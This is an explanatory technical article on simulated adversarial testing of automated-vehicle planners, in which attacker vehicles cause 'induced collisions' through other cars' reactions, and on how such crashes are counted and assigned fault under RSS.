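# Driving simulation attacks that cause a crash through other vehicles' reactions

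## Background: planners, simulated traffic and adversarial scenarios

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that chooses its path. Engineers test planners for faults in simulated traffic. In some tests, a computer search controls one or more of the other simulated vehicles, called attackers, and looks for behaviour that makes the planner crash. Often the attacker simply drives into the planner's car, but it can also cause a crash without colliding with anything. For example, it might brake hard, making a second vehicle swerve into the path of the planner's car, which then hits it. This is called an induced collision. Whether it points to a fault in the planner depends a good deal on how the simulator moves the second vehicle.

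### What a planner does, and why engineers test it in simulation

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, give a definition that fits most of the work in this field. Their planner comprises prediction (where the other vehicles will go), planning and control. It takes in a map and the past trajectories of the surrounding vehicles, and it puts out the future trajectory of the vehicle it controls, the ego vehicle. As a formula, the planner $f$ computes the ego state at time $t$ as

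$$y^{plan}_t = f(y^{plan}_{<t},\; Y_{<t},\; M)$$

where $y^{plan}_{<t}$ is the ego vehicle's own past, $Y_{<t}$ holds the past states of all the other vehicles (position, heading, speed and rate of turn), and $M$ is the map.

This definition excludes perception. The planner receives the true positions of the other vehicles, so a crash cannot come from a car that the cameras missed. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) instead tests the whole driving system, including perception. Whenever it moves a vehicle, it also regenerates the data that the ego vehicle's laser scanner would have returned.

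Recorded driving contains few of the moments that matter most for such software, because near-collisions are rare on real roads. Rempe and colleagues point out that they become rarer as the systems improve. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of short traffic recordings, the ego vehicle never moves in 20.44% of the slices, and no other road user is within 10 metres in 30.39% of the opening frames. Staging near-misses on a real road would be dangerous, so engineers create them in simulation. Simulation suits planners better than camera systems, because planners work from positions and maps, so the simulated world need not look real.

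### Replayed and reactive traffic

In an open-loop test, the planner produces only one plan. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give the system one second of sensor data and take its five-second plan. They then move the ego vehicle along that plan and the other vehicles along their own paths, and count the collisions. A planner on the road would revise its plan many times in those five seconds.

Closed-loop simulation allows for the revisions. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. At each step, the planner uses the map and the history so far to compute the next ego state, and the simulator uses the same history to compute the next state of every other vehicle. Both then repeat the process from the new scene. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) runs this cycle ten times a second.

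In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles need not respond to the ego vehicle. In log replay, the simulator puts every other vehicle where the recording had it at that moment, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. Peng and colleagues list two public benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, that are closed-loop for the planner but have non-reactive traffic.

Replaying recorded traffic is accurate as long as the planner drives as the recorded driver did. Zhang and colleagues built 2,636 test scenarios to study what happens when it drives differently. They generated alternative ego trajectories in recorded scenes, kept those that clearly departed from the recording and got in other vehicles' way, and replayed the surrounding traffic unchanged. In 83.46% of the scenarios, at least one vehicle collided with the ego vehicle. Because they selected scenarios in which the ego vehicle obstructed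 others, this figure can't be used to estimate how often replay fails in ordinary testing.

Replay has a more basic problem for induced collisions. For example, on a road with two lanes in the same direction, the attacker drives in the right lane at 15 metres per second, and a second car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. The planner's car is in the left lane, a little further back. The attacker brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after 2.5 seconds. A human driver in the second car would either brake or move into the left lane and force the planner to respond. If the planner brakes too late, it hits the second car, which is then the intermediary, the vehicle whose reaction carries the disturbance from attacker to planner.

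Under log replay, the second car stays in its lane at its recorded 15 metres per second and runs into the back of the attacker after about 2.6 seconds, while the planner drives past. No other attacker behaviour would help, because the second car's path does not depend on what the attacker does. The planner can still swerve away from an attacker and hit a replayed car, although that car will not brake as a human driver might.

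An intermediary therefore requires reactive traffic, meaning simulated vehicles that respond to others. The older kind follows rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and its time gap to the vehicle ahead. Peng and colleagues object that IDM vehicles respond only to the vehicle in front. In the example, an IDM car without a separate lane-changing rule would brake behind the attacker but could not swerve into the planner's lane.

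The newer kind is the traffic model, a neural network trained on recorded driving to generate the motion of all the vehicles in a scene. These models react, but imperfectly. In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, log replay produced an average of 0.98 vehicles per scenario that collided with the ego vehicle and were at fault. With six learned models, the average ranged from 0.14 to 0.62. Three of the models averaged about 0.01 in a separate test where they also controlled the ego vehicle and could coordinate every vehicle's movements, which is not possible when the planner under test drives the ego vehicle. When an intermediary reacts badly in simulation, the cause may therefore be a weak traffic model, and a human driver in the same place might have coped.

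Some simulators mix replayed and reactive vehicles. Peng and colleagues score each vehicle by its distance, relative speed and heading with respect to the ego vehicle, let the top scorers react, and replay the rest. Mixing can also make a simulation more stable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports its most robust collision results on recorded scenes with half the traffic reactive and half replayed. However, mixing can prevent induced collisions, because a car that is close to the attacker but far from the ego vehicle may be replayed, and then it cannot react to the attacker and affect the ego vehicle in turn.

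### Searching for a crash

Adversarial scenario generation treats the hunt for failures as an optimisation problem. With $Y$ for the trajectories of the non-ego vehicles, Rempe and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{Y}\; L_{adv}(Y, Y^{plan}), \qquad Y^{plan} = f(Y, M)$$

The loss $L_{adv}$ is low when the planner crashes or comes close to crashing. The planner's trajectory $Y^{plan}$ depends on $Y$, so every change to the traffic requires rerunning the planner. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) state the problem for a single opponent whose recorded path the search may alter, and they explicitly require the altered path to belong to a set of valid trajectories.

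A valid scenario needs physically possible motion and plausible behaviour. Most methods compute positions from acceleration and steering with a simplified vehicle model, commonly the "kinematic bicycle model", which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel and prevents it from sliding sideways. Plausible behaviour includes staying on the road, keeping clear of bystanders and resembling recorded driving. Nie and colleagues warn that aggressive searches without enough of these limits produce vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to intercept the ego vehicle.

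Some methods impose the limits as penalties in the cost function and others as hard conditions. Nie and colleagues argue that map limits should be hard conditions, since a trajectory through a building is invalid. Wang and colleagues go further and rule out any attacker path that would hit another vehicle or the ego vehicle on its recorded drive, so the recorded drive remains a collision-free way through the altered scene.

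The cost function also affects which crashes the search finds. Against one planner, Wang and colleagues obtained collisions in 32.0% of scenarios with a cost that combined a penalty for collisions with any other road user and a term for straying from the human driver's path. A cost that measured only the closest distance to the ego vehicle produced collisions in 13.5%. A cost based on the distance between attacker and planner also pulls the two together, whereas one that counts any crash of the planner allows the attacker to induce a collision with another road user.

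The search method depends partly on how much access testers have to the planner. With white-box access, they can look inside the planner and compute how its output changes with its input. With black-box access, they can only submit a scene and observe the trajectory the planner returns. Rempe and colleagues assume black-box access because many planners in practical use are either inaccessible or not differentiable.

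**Gradients.** A gradient search computes the derivative of the cost with respect to each of the attacker's actions, then adjusts all of them at once in the direction that lowers the cost. The derivative normally has to pass through every step between action and crash, including the planner, so white-box access helps. Some methods avoid differentiating through the planner itself. STRIVE (Rempe and colleagues) replaces it with a learned stand-in, and *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) differentiates only through the vehicles' motion. Diffusion models, which generate trajectories by refining random noise step by step, can use the same kind of derivative to steer the refinement towards a crash.

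**Black-box optimisation.** Here the search needs only a score for each attempt. Wang and colleagues choose a vehicle near the ego vehicle, propose a change to its acceleration and the curvature of its path, and replace the result with the nearest feasible trajectory. They run the driving system on the altered scene, score the outcome and store it. The algorithm chooses its next proposal in the light of the stored results. They compared several algorithms against one planner, in open loop:

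| Search algorithm | Queries to the driving system | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | – | 8.5% |
| Bandit-based gradient estimation | 100 | 14.6% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| Gradient estimation by sampling (NES) | 400 | 19.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |

Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the most promising values to try next. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead to the small number of quantities to adjust and to an objective function too erratic for estimated gradients to be useful. The collision percentages in the table combine crashes with vehicles that the search altered and crashes with vehicles that it did not.

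The third approach, **reinforcement learning**, trains an attacker by trial and error. The attacker receives a reward when the planner gets into danger, and uses it to improve its policy, a rule that maps the current scene to the next action. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats the scenario generator as the learning agent and the ego vehicle as part of the environment. Like black-box optimisation, the method works without derivatives of the score, which is the reason *AuthSim* (2025) gives for using it. A trained attacker can respond to the planner's moves during a run, whereas the other two approaches usually set a path in advance. According to Nie and colleagues, such attackers transfer poorly to new settings and tend to exploit loopholes in the reward by driving unrealistically.

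### The usual set-up in 2025 and 2026

Three platforms recur in these experiments. CARLA is an open-source urban driving simulator with artificial traffic and simulated cameras and laser scanners. nuScenes is a dataset of recorded drives that researchers first used for open-loop forecasting and now also use as the starting point for closed-loop runs. nuPlan pairs more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving with a closed-loop simulator for planners.

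In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent scenario generators and found that most steer a single, pre-assigned attacker, while the planner under test drives the ego vehicle as a separate program in a closed-loop simulation. The rest of the traffic commonly reacts. For example, in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) search over the steering and acceleration of one target vehicle while all the others follow a car-following model in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Their search produced a collision in 85% of episodes, compared with none when the target vehicle followed the same model as the rest.

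These set-ups can produce an induced collision because they include an attacker, a planner and reactive bystanders, but their scoring often doesn't count such collisions separately. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires the designated attacker itself to hit the ego vehicle, and its collision rate counts only crashes between those two. Wu and colleagues give their highest reward to any crash at the ego vehicle's front edge while it moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, whether or not the other party is the attacker, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish induced collisions from direct ones.

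## What counts as an induced collision

A collision is direct if the attacker and the planner touch, and induced if the attacker causes the planner to crash without touching it. To count induced collisions, a tester needs a record of which vehicles touched and some evidence of what caused the crash, because a crash between the planner and a bystander may have nothing to do with the attacker. The record is easier to get than the evidence. If a run contains several impacts, the planner's first one should decide the label, because a car that has already crashed can slide into almost anything.

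### The two routes

On the intermediary route, the attacker provokes another vehicle into colliding with the planner. For example, the attacker brakes, and the car behind it swerves into the planner's path. On the luring route, the attacker provokes the planner itself, which reacts and hits a third vehicle or an obstacle. For example, the attacker drifts towards the planner's lane without entering it, and the planner steers away and hits the barrier or a car on its other side. Only the intermediary route needs reactive traffic, because on the luring route the reaction that causes the crash comes from the planner, which is the software under test.

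Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether an attacker could make another car crash without hitting it, and rewarded theirs for any crash in which the tested car was at fault. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, wrote the no-contact condition into the attacker's goal. Their attacker, vehicle 0, leads a line of cars numbered 1 to $N$, all running adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance to the car ahead). With $d_{i,j}$ for the distance between cars $i$ and $j$, the attacker tries to satisfy

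$$F\bigvee_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(d_{i,i+1}\le d_{safe}\right)\;\wedge\; G\left(d_{0,1}>d_{safe}\right)$$

Here $F$ means "at some time" and $G$ means "at all times". Two cars behind the attacker must at some time be closer to each other than a threshold distance, while the attacker always stays farther than that distance from the car directly behind it.

The experiments used CARLA to simulate three followers on a straight highway, in traffic assumed to be too dense for lane changes. The kind of crash depended largely on the spacing between vehicles. In one set of trials, the attacker braked in a fixed pattern whose parameters were chosen by Bayesian optimisation. When the followers aimed for gaps of 2, 3 or 4 metres, the first follower hit the attacker in all 300 trials. At 5 metres, this happened in 9 of 100. Most of the successful attacks with fixed patterns came at gaps of 5 to 7 metres. A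 very close follower apparently hits the attacker before the disturbance can travel further back.

The disturbance can also pass through more than one car. In the same set of trials, the search found 246 successful attacks, and in 63% of them the second follower hit the first. In the remainder the crash came one place further back, so two cars relayed the attacker's braking. Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, gives a rough formula for how far such a chain can run. Car number $\lambda$ in the line crashes if

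$$\lambda b < \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + \lambda v \delta$$

where $b$ is the gap between cars, $v$ their speed, $\delta$ the reaction time, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. In effect the formula has the first car stop dead and each driver react only after the one in front. At 130 km/h with two-second gaps, raising the reaction time from 1.5 to 1.9 seconds is enough for more than 25 cars to crash. Groza's adversary gets that delay by tampering with brake lights, so nobody needs to drive badly.

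Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues define their goal as an outcome, so a run in which two followers collided for reasons unrelated to the attack would also satisfy it. Such a collision is unlikely on an otherwise clear road with identical controllers, but it could happen often in a busy urban scene with an imperfect traffic model.

### The counterfactual test

Two reruns of the scene, each with one change, can show whether the attacker caused a crash through another vehicle's reaction. The first returns the attacker to normal driving and leaves everything else as it was. If the planner still crashes, the crash did not depend on the attack. If the crash disappears, the second rerun restores the attack and changes only the intermediary's reaction. If the crash disappears again, it depended on that reaction too, and the disturbance reached the planner through the intermediary.

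In symbols, let $C(a, r)$ be 1 if the planner crashes when the attacker behaves as $a$ and the intermediary reacts by rule $r$, and 0 if it does not. Write $a^*$ for the attack, $a_0$ for normal driving and $r'$ for a different reaction. A crash without contact between attacker and planner took the intermediary route if

$$C(a^*, r) = 1, \qquad C(a_0, r) = 0, \qquad C(a^*, r') = 0$$

"Everything else" has to mean the map, the starting positions and speeds, and the rules by which the vehicles respond, but not their paths. If the tester froze the intermediary's path in the first rerun, the intermediary would still brake hard behind an attacker that was no longer braking, and the planner would still hit it. The test would then wrongly indicate that the attacker had not caused the collision.

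When a traffic model draws each reaction partly at random, a crash can disappear on a rerun by chance. The tester can control for this by reusing the same random numbers, or by running both versions many times and comparing how often the planner crashes.

The tester has to define "normal driving" and choose the alternative reaction $r'$. Normal driving might be the attacker's recorded path or the path an ordinary traffic model would generate for the attacker, and the two can give different answers about whether a collision was induced. The alternative reaction should be something a driver might plausibly do, since an absurd one can remove almost any crash or create a new one.

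On the luring route, the second rerun changes the planner's reaction, for example by making it hold its lane. If no crash occurs, the threat did not require the planner to swerve. If the planner hits the attacker instead of the third vehicle, the original swerve avoided one collision but led to another, and it looks more reasonable.

### A three-car example (own arithmetic)

Three cars drive in one lane at 20 m/s. The attacker leads, the intermediary follows 10 metres behind it, and the planner is 7 metres behind the intermediary. The attacker starts braking at 6 m/s² at time 0. The intermediary starts braking at 8 m/s² at 0.3 seconds, and the planner at 6 m/s² at 0.5 seconds. Each car brakes at a constant rate, and none of them steers.

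While all three are braking, the gap between attacker and intermediary is

$$10 - 3t^2 + 4(t-0.3)^2$$

metres. It is smallest at 1.2 seconds, when it measures 8.9 metres, and then it grows, because the intermediary is braking harder than the car in front. The gap between intermediary and planner is

$$7 - 4(t-0.3)^2 + 3(t-0.5)^2$$

The gap between the planner and the intermediary shrinks to zero at about 2.4 seconds. The planner is then travelling at about 8.4 m/s and the intermediary at 2.9 m/s, so they collide at a closing speed of about 5.5 m/s. At that moment, the attacker is more than 10 metres ahead of the nearest car.

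The table gives the result of changing one car's behaviour at a time.

| Change | Smallest gap, attacker to intermediary | Smallest gap, intermediary to planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 m | crash at about 2.4 s |
| Attacker keeps driving at 20 m/s | 10 m | 7 m |
| Intermediary brakes at 6 m/s² | 4 m | 3 m |
| Planner brakes at 8 m/s² | 8.9 m | 3 m |

The second and third rows are the two parts of the counterfactual test. The crash requires both the attack and the intermediary's hard braking, so it is an induced collision by the intermediary route.

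The intermediary could have avoided a crash by braking steadily at any rate between about 5.4 and 6.6 m/s². With weaker braking it hits the attacker, and with harder braking the planner hits it. If the tester had rerun the scenario with no reaction from the intermediary, it would have hit the attacker after about 1.8 seconds, and the rerun would have shown little about the original crash. With the same attacker and planner, a simulated car that always brakes at 8 m/s² will produce this collision, but one that brakes only as hard as it must may not.

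The last row shows that the planner could have avoided the crash by braking at more than about 7.1 m/s² from the same moment, or by following at 12.4 metres instead of 7. So the attacker caused the crash, but the planner was also following too closely for the way it brakes.

### Cause and fault

Fault requires a rule about how each driver ought to behave. The rule set that this literature borrows most readily is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It puts into mathematics one reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The five rules it starts from are, in paraphrase:

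1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way that others have not given.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS defines a safe following distance. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect:

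$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by up to $a$, and then it brakes at $b_{min}$ or more. The front car brakes at $b_{max}$ or less. The bracket with a plus sign turns a negative result into zero.

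When the gap is shorter than $d_{min}$, the situation is dangerous and RSS requires a "proper response" from the rear car. After its response time, the car must brake at $b_{min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If a crash follows and one car did not respond properly, that car is responsible. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule in general as a condition paired with a proper response, where the condition must guarantee that the response is safe to carry out. A backup system can use the same pair, taking over from the main driving software when the condition fails and executing the response.

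In the three-car example, the RSS safe distance is 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 metres, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds with no acceleration, braking of 6 m/s² for the planner and up to 8 m/s² for the car ahead of it. The planner starts braking only 0.2 seconds after the intermediary does, but even with that response time the formula gives 12.3 metres. The planner's gap was 7 metres, so under RSS it was already in a dangerous situation before the attacker braked, and it should have been dropping back.

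The intermediary responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs a gap of 6 metres behind a car that can brake equally hard, and it had 10. The rules on following distance allow a front car to brake at any rate up to $b_{max}$, so the attacker broke none of them. Under RSS, the planner alone is therefore at fault, although the crash would not have happened without the attacker.

This verdict depends on the parameters. Suppose regulators decided that drivers need only expect the car ahead to brake at 6 m/s². With a 0.5-second response time, the safe distance falls to 10 metres, and the planner is still too close. With a 0.2-second response time, it falls to 4 metres, so the planner's gap satisfies the rule and the intermediary brakes harder than the rule assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and want regulators to set the values. Assuming very hard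 braking makes the model safer but produces extremely defensive driving. They show that nobody in a single lane hits the car ahead if everyone stays within the assumptions and responds properly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) likewise presents RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a guide to driving.

Courts start from a similar presumption about the rear driver but give more weight to why the car in front stopped. Mondaq's *In New York A Sudden Stop On Highway Provides Non-Negligent Explanation* explains that in New York, hitting a stopped or stopping vehicle from behind counts as evidence of negligence, and a sudden stop by the car in front is usually no defence. An unexplained stop on a highway where traffic is moving can be an exception. In *Correa v. Cannon* (2025), the rear driver testified that the car ahead stopped for no apparent reason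 with a clear road in front of it. An appeal court reversed a ruling against the rear driver and held that fault had to be decided at trial. A judge applying that reasoning to the three-car example might well want to know why the attacker braked, which is not part of the RSS distance formula.

Under RSS, a cut-in also affects who is at fault, because of the second rule. WKBW's *New York State Police warn truck drivers about staged crashes on Thruway* reports a case in which a car driver claimed that a truck had hit him from behind as he drove straight ahead. Video showed the car moving directly in front of the truck and braking, and the police ticketed the car's driver. That collision was direct, but the same reasoning applies to induced ones. An attacker that cuts in closely ahead of the intermediary and makes it brake may share the fault for a collision behind the intermediary.

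### Hard cases

Suppose the planner is instead the middle car in the three-car example. The attacker brakes, the planner correctly brakes at 8 m/s² and stays well clear of the attacker, and the car behind hits the planner at 2.4 seconds. The collision is induced because the attacker caused it without touching either car, even though the rear car is at fault under RSS. It belongs to the luring route because the planner's reaction to the attacker led to the crash.

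The planner could perhaps still be improved, because gentler braking, at about 6 m/s², would have kept both its neighbours out of a crash. The fifth rule of RSS, read loosely, might even require this. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep a front car's duties to the cars behind it to a minimum because those duties could contradict its duties to the vehicle ahead. If RSS obliged a front car to speed up for a follower approaching fast, the same car might also have to brake for the vehicle ahead of it. As RSS stands, a car can work out its duty to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. A tester who wants planners to take account of the traffic behind them can fairly count this crash as a weakness, but should not call it the planner's fault.

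In another case, the attacker rams a car and shoves it into the planner. This meets the literal definition of an induced collision, because the attacker never touches the planner and the crash would not happen if the attacker drove normally. But it may fail the second half of the test, because the impact determines where the struck car goes. If a different reaction from that car's driver would change nothing, the car is hardly an intermediary. Such crashes reveal little about how planners cope with other drivers' reactions, and a count of the two routes should list them separately.

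The first half of the test can fail when there are two attackers. For example, one might brake in front of the intermediary while the other swerves at it from the side, when either action alone would have made the intermediary brake hard enough for the planner to hit it. If only one attacker is returned to normal driving, the other still causes the crash, so testing them one at a time makes both look harmless. Any method that attributes a crash to vehicles by leaving out one at a time has the same problem. The remedy is to return both to normal, check that the crash disappears, and then restore each attack separately to see whether it is enough to cause the crash. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of adversarial vehicles.

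In the last case, several vehicles close in on a planner until it has no safe move left. Suppose attackers approach from the left and from behind, without contact, while a bystander vehicle ahead brakes. If the planner hits the bystander, the collision is induced, even though by then no steering or braking could have prevented it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a boxed-in car to show why no planner can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. No action available to the car ensures that its neighbours will not hit it, and it could stay out of such positions only by avoiding every road with more than two lanes. Under RSS, blame then depends on whether the planner kept its distances and responded properly while the gap was closing. The contact record cannot show whether the planner had a way out a few seconds earlier, which is a separate question from blame.

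### Induced collisions on real roads

Insurance fraudsters have long used other people's reactions to cause crashes. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described the "swoop and squat", in which three vehicles box in a truck. The "swoop" car cuts across from the left and makes the "squat" car in front of the truck brake. The third car blocks the truck's way out to the right, so the truck hits the squat car. According to *California Staged or Fraudulent Car Accidents on the Rise*, a law firm's guide that cites the National Insurance Crime Bureau, the swoop car then races off, and the victim is typically held responsible for the damage and injuries.

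The swoop car causes the crash without touching the truck, much as the attacker does in the three-car example. However, the squat car is an accomplice rather than a true intermediary, so the truck's collision with it is a direct collision with a second attacker. The third car only drives alongside, which looks like normal driving, so making it drive normally would change nothing, but removing it might let the truck avoid the crash.

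The California Department of Insurance (2021) reported a case that is closer to the definition. Two people staged a sudden stop on a Los Angeles freeway, and a Mercedes driver who had no part in the scheme hit their car from behind. A Toyota, which the department called an unintended victim, then hit the back of the Mercedes. For the Toyota, this was an induced collision with an innocent intermediary. However, the Mercedes lost speed partly by hitting the attackers' car, and the scene cannot be rerun to test whether its braking alone would have caused the second crash.

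American crash-reporting rules also cover vehicles that contribute to a crash without hitting anything. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA and in force since June 2025, requires named companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or partial driver assistance. It counts such a vehicle as involved in a crash if the vehicle hits something, or if its steering, braking, acceleration or other operation contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact.

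If the attacker in the three-car example were a driverless taxi, and the crash behind it left one of the other cars needing a tow, the company responsible for the taxi would have to report the crash within five days of learning of it, even if the taxi was undamaged. If the likely property damage is $1,000 or less and none of the more serious criteria applies, the order requires a report only if the automated vehicle was the sole vehicle involved or itself struck another vehicle or object. The company would therefore not have to report a small bump that the taxi induced behind it. The order also applies only if the automation was engaged during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it, so the company would not have to report a crash between two conventional cars induced by a human driving the taxi with the automation long switched off.

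## One attacker exploiting how others react

An attacker can make two other cars collide while controlling only its own. The planner and the rules or traffic model that drive the other cars stay fixed during a test, so a learning attacker can treat them all as part of its environment and learn through repeated attempts which of its movements make them brake or swerve. Attackers rewarded equally for direct and induced collisions have mostly produced direct ones. When the attacker is penalized for making contact itself, induced collisions can become more common than direct ones.

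### A learned attacker on a three-lane highway

The idea of beating an opponent without attacking it directly came from contests between simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained humanoid robots against opponents whose behaviour stayed fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, who based their 2020 highway experiment on this work, the attacking robots reliably won with movements that looked random and uncoordinated.

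The planner in the highway experiment was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning. It observed the six nearest cars and chose among 12 actions, each combining a speed command (hold, accelerate, brake or brake hard) with a lane command (stay, go left or go right). A rule-based safety check could replace a dangerous choice.

The attacker was one extra car that started near the planner. It had only black-box access, observing the surrounding cars and the planner's current action. It learned by double deep Q-learning over 100,000 episodes. In this method, a neural network estimates how much reward will eventually follow each possible action, and the attacker picks the action with the highest estimate. A second network corrects the first one's overestimates.

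The attacker earned 1 point if the planner crashed into any car, was at fault under rules adapted from RSS, and made no attempt to avoid the crash in the last step. It earned 0.5 if the planner braked hard or tried to abandon its lane change. It earned slightly less for crashes between two cars that were both changing lanes. The attacker lost no points when the planner ran into it, but lost up to 1 point if the other car was at fault, 1 if the planner left its neighbourhood, and 0.05 for every step.

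Zhang and colleagues then ran the planner for a million episodes at each of three traffic densities, with and without the attacker. They recorded how many crashes of each type involved the attacker. Subtracting these from the totals shows that the attacker was not involved in 97 of 1,829 crashes with 10 cars, 46 of 1,203 with 15, and 234 of 1,275 with 20.

Those totals are doubtful because one category is defined as crashes in which the other car was at fault, but the results list it among the crashes for which the planner was responsible. The table leaves this category out.

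| Cars | Planner's crashes, no attacker | Planner's crashes, one attacker | Of these, crashes with another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 96 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 45 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 55 |

The planner hit the attacker in 92 to 94% of its crashes. The rest can't all count as induced, because the planner also crashed occasionally with no attacker present. With 15 cars, it hit other cars less often with an attacker than without one. The 20-car figures may also contain misprints, because they include 36 crashes of one type that did not involve the attacker, while the other two densities have none of that type.

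The clearest sign of induced collisions is a type of crash in which the planner changes lane into another car without trying to abandon the manoeuvre. This never happened in three million episodes without an attacker. With an attacker, the planner hit a bystander this way 35, 19 and 12 times at the three densities. Those 66 crashes very probably depended on the attacker, though it is unclear from the counts whether it provoked the planner or the bystander.

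Even direct attacks seldom worked, since the planner crashed in only about one episode in a thousand. The reward probably explains why so few of the crashes were induced. An induced collision needs a third car in the right place at the right moment, and the attacker lost points while waiting for one. The attacker also got no more points for an induced collision than for letting the planner run into it.

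The attack did expose a weakness in how the planner had learned. In one episode, the planner could either brake and let the car behind hit it or run into the car ahead, and it chose the latter. Its training had penalised all collisions equally, which gave it no incentive to choose the crash that would not have been its fault.

### A lead car and three cruise controls

In the D4+ experiments of Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, three cars follow the attacker on adaptive cruise control. The attacker has to cause a crash among them without being involved in it. If the second follower hits the first, the second can represent the planner and the first the intermediary.

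Each follower sets its acceleration by the car directly ahead:

$$a_i = K_p\,(x_{i-1} - x_i - d) + K_v\,(v_{i-1} - v_i)$$

Here $x$ is position, $v$ is speed, $d$ is the target following distance, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ set how strongly the car corrects errors in distance and speed. When the car ahead is far enough away, the follower switches to ordinary cruise control and returns to its target speed. The attacker therefore has no effect on the second follower until the first follower has reacted.

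The search needs a score that tells it how close an unsuccessful attempt came. Temporal logic supplies one, called robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the objective and negative if it does not. For this objective, the usual rules give

$$\rho = \min\Big\{\max_{t,i}\big[d_{safe}-d_{i,i+1}(t)\big],\;\; \min_t\big[d_{0,1}(t)-d_{safe}\big]\Big\}$$

The first term measures how close two followers came to each other, and the second measures how much room the attacker kept. Suppose the threshold is 5 metres between the centres of two cars. On the first attempt, the followers come within 6.5 metres of each other and the attacker keeps at least 9 metres away, so the terms are −1.5 and 4, and the score is the smaller of the two, −1.5. When the attacker brakes harder, the distances fall to 4.8 and 5.5 metres and the score rises to 0.2, which counts as a success. If it brakes harder still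 and the distances fall to 4.5 and 4.9 metres, the score drops to −0.1 because the attacker has come too close to the crash.

This score has no usable gradient, so Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared two black-box search methods, Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method draws attacks from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the attacks that scored well, and draws again.

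In *D4*, the 2024 predecessor of D4+, the attacker could only adjust the parameters of a fixed pattern. D4+ reuses two such patterns, a "persistent" one and an "intermittent" one with two separate bursts of throttle or braking. It adds free-form attacks, in which the search chooses a series of throttle and brake levels joined by a smooth curve.

| Attack | Successes, Bayesian optimisation | Successes, cross-entropy |
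|---|---|---|
| Persistent pattern | 246 | 185 |
| Intermittent pattern | 178 | 169 |
| Free-form, starting from rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Free-form, at steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

The free-form rows cover more conditions than the other two. They use set distances from 3 to 15 metres, each at three target speeds, with 100 attempts per combination. If the tests included every whole metre, each method made 3,900 attempts per row, and Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 41% of them from rest and 47% at steady speed.

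These percentages are weak evidence of how dangerous such a road would be. Bayesian optimisation returns to settings that have already worked, so many of its successes may be nearly identical. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues attribute the lower cross-entropy counts to broader exploration and too few attempts for the method to converge. They also infer that traffic is more vulnerable at steady speed than when starting from rest. The totals support this, but at the highest speed, 30 metres per second, Bayesian optimisation found more attacks when traffic started from rest (654) than when it was already at steady speed (557).

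Grouping the successful free-form attacks revealed a common sequence. The attacker accelerates away from the line of vehicles behind it, opening a gap, and the followers speed up too. It then brakes hard, protected by the gap. The first follower slows sharply, and the second runs into the first because it is still travelling fast and has only its short set distance in which to stop. If nobody crashes, the attacker repeats the sequence while the line is still unsettled. When starting from rest, the attacker holds the line back before pulling away, which gives the followers the same room to build up speed.

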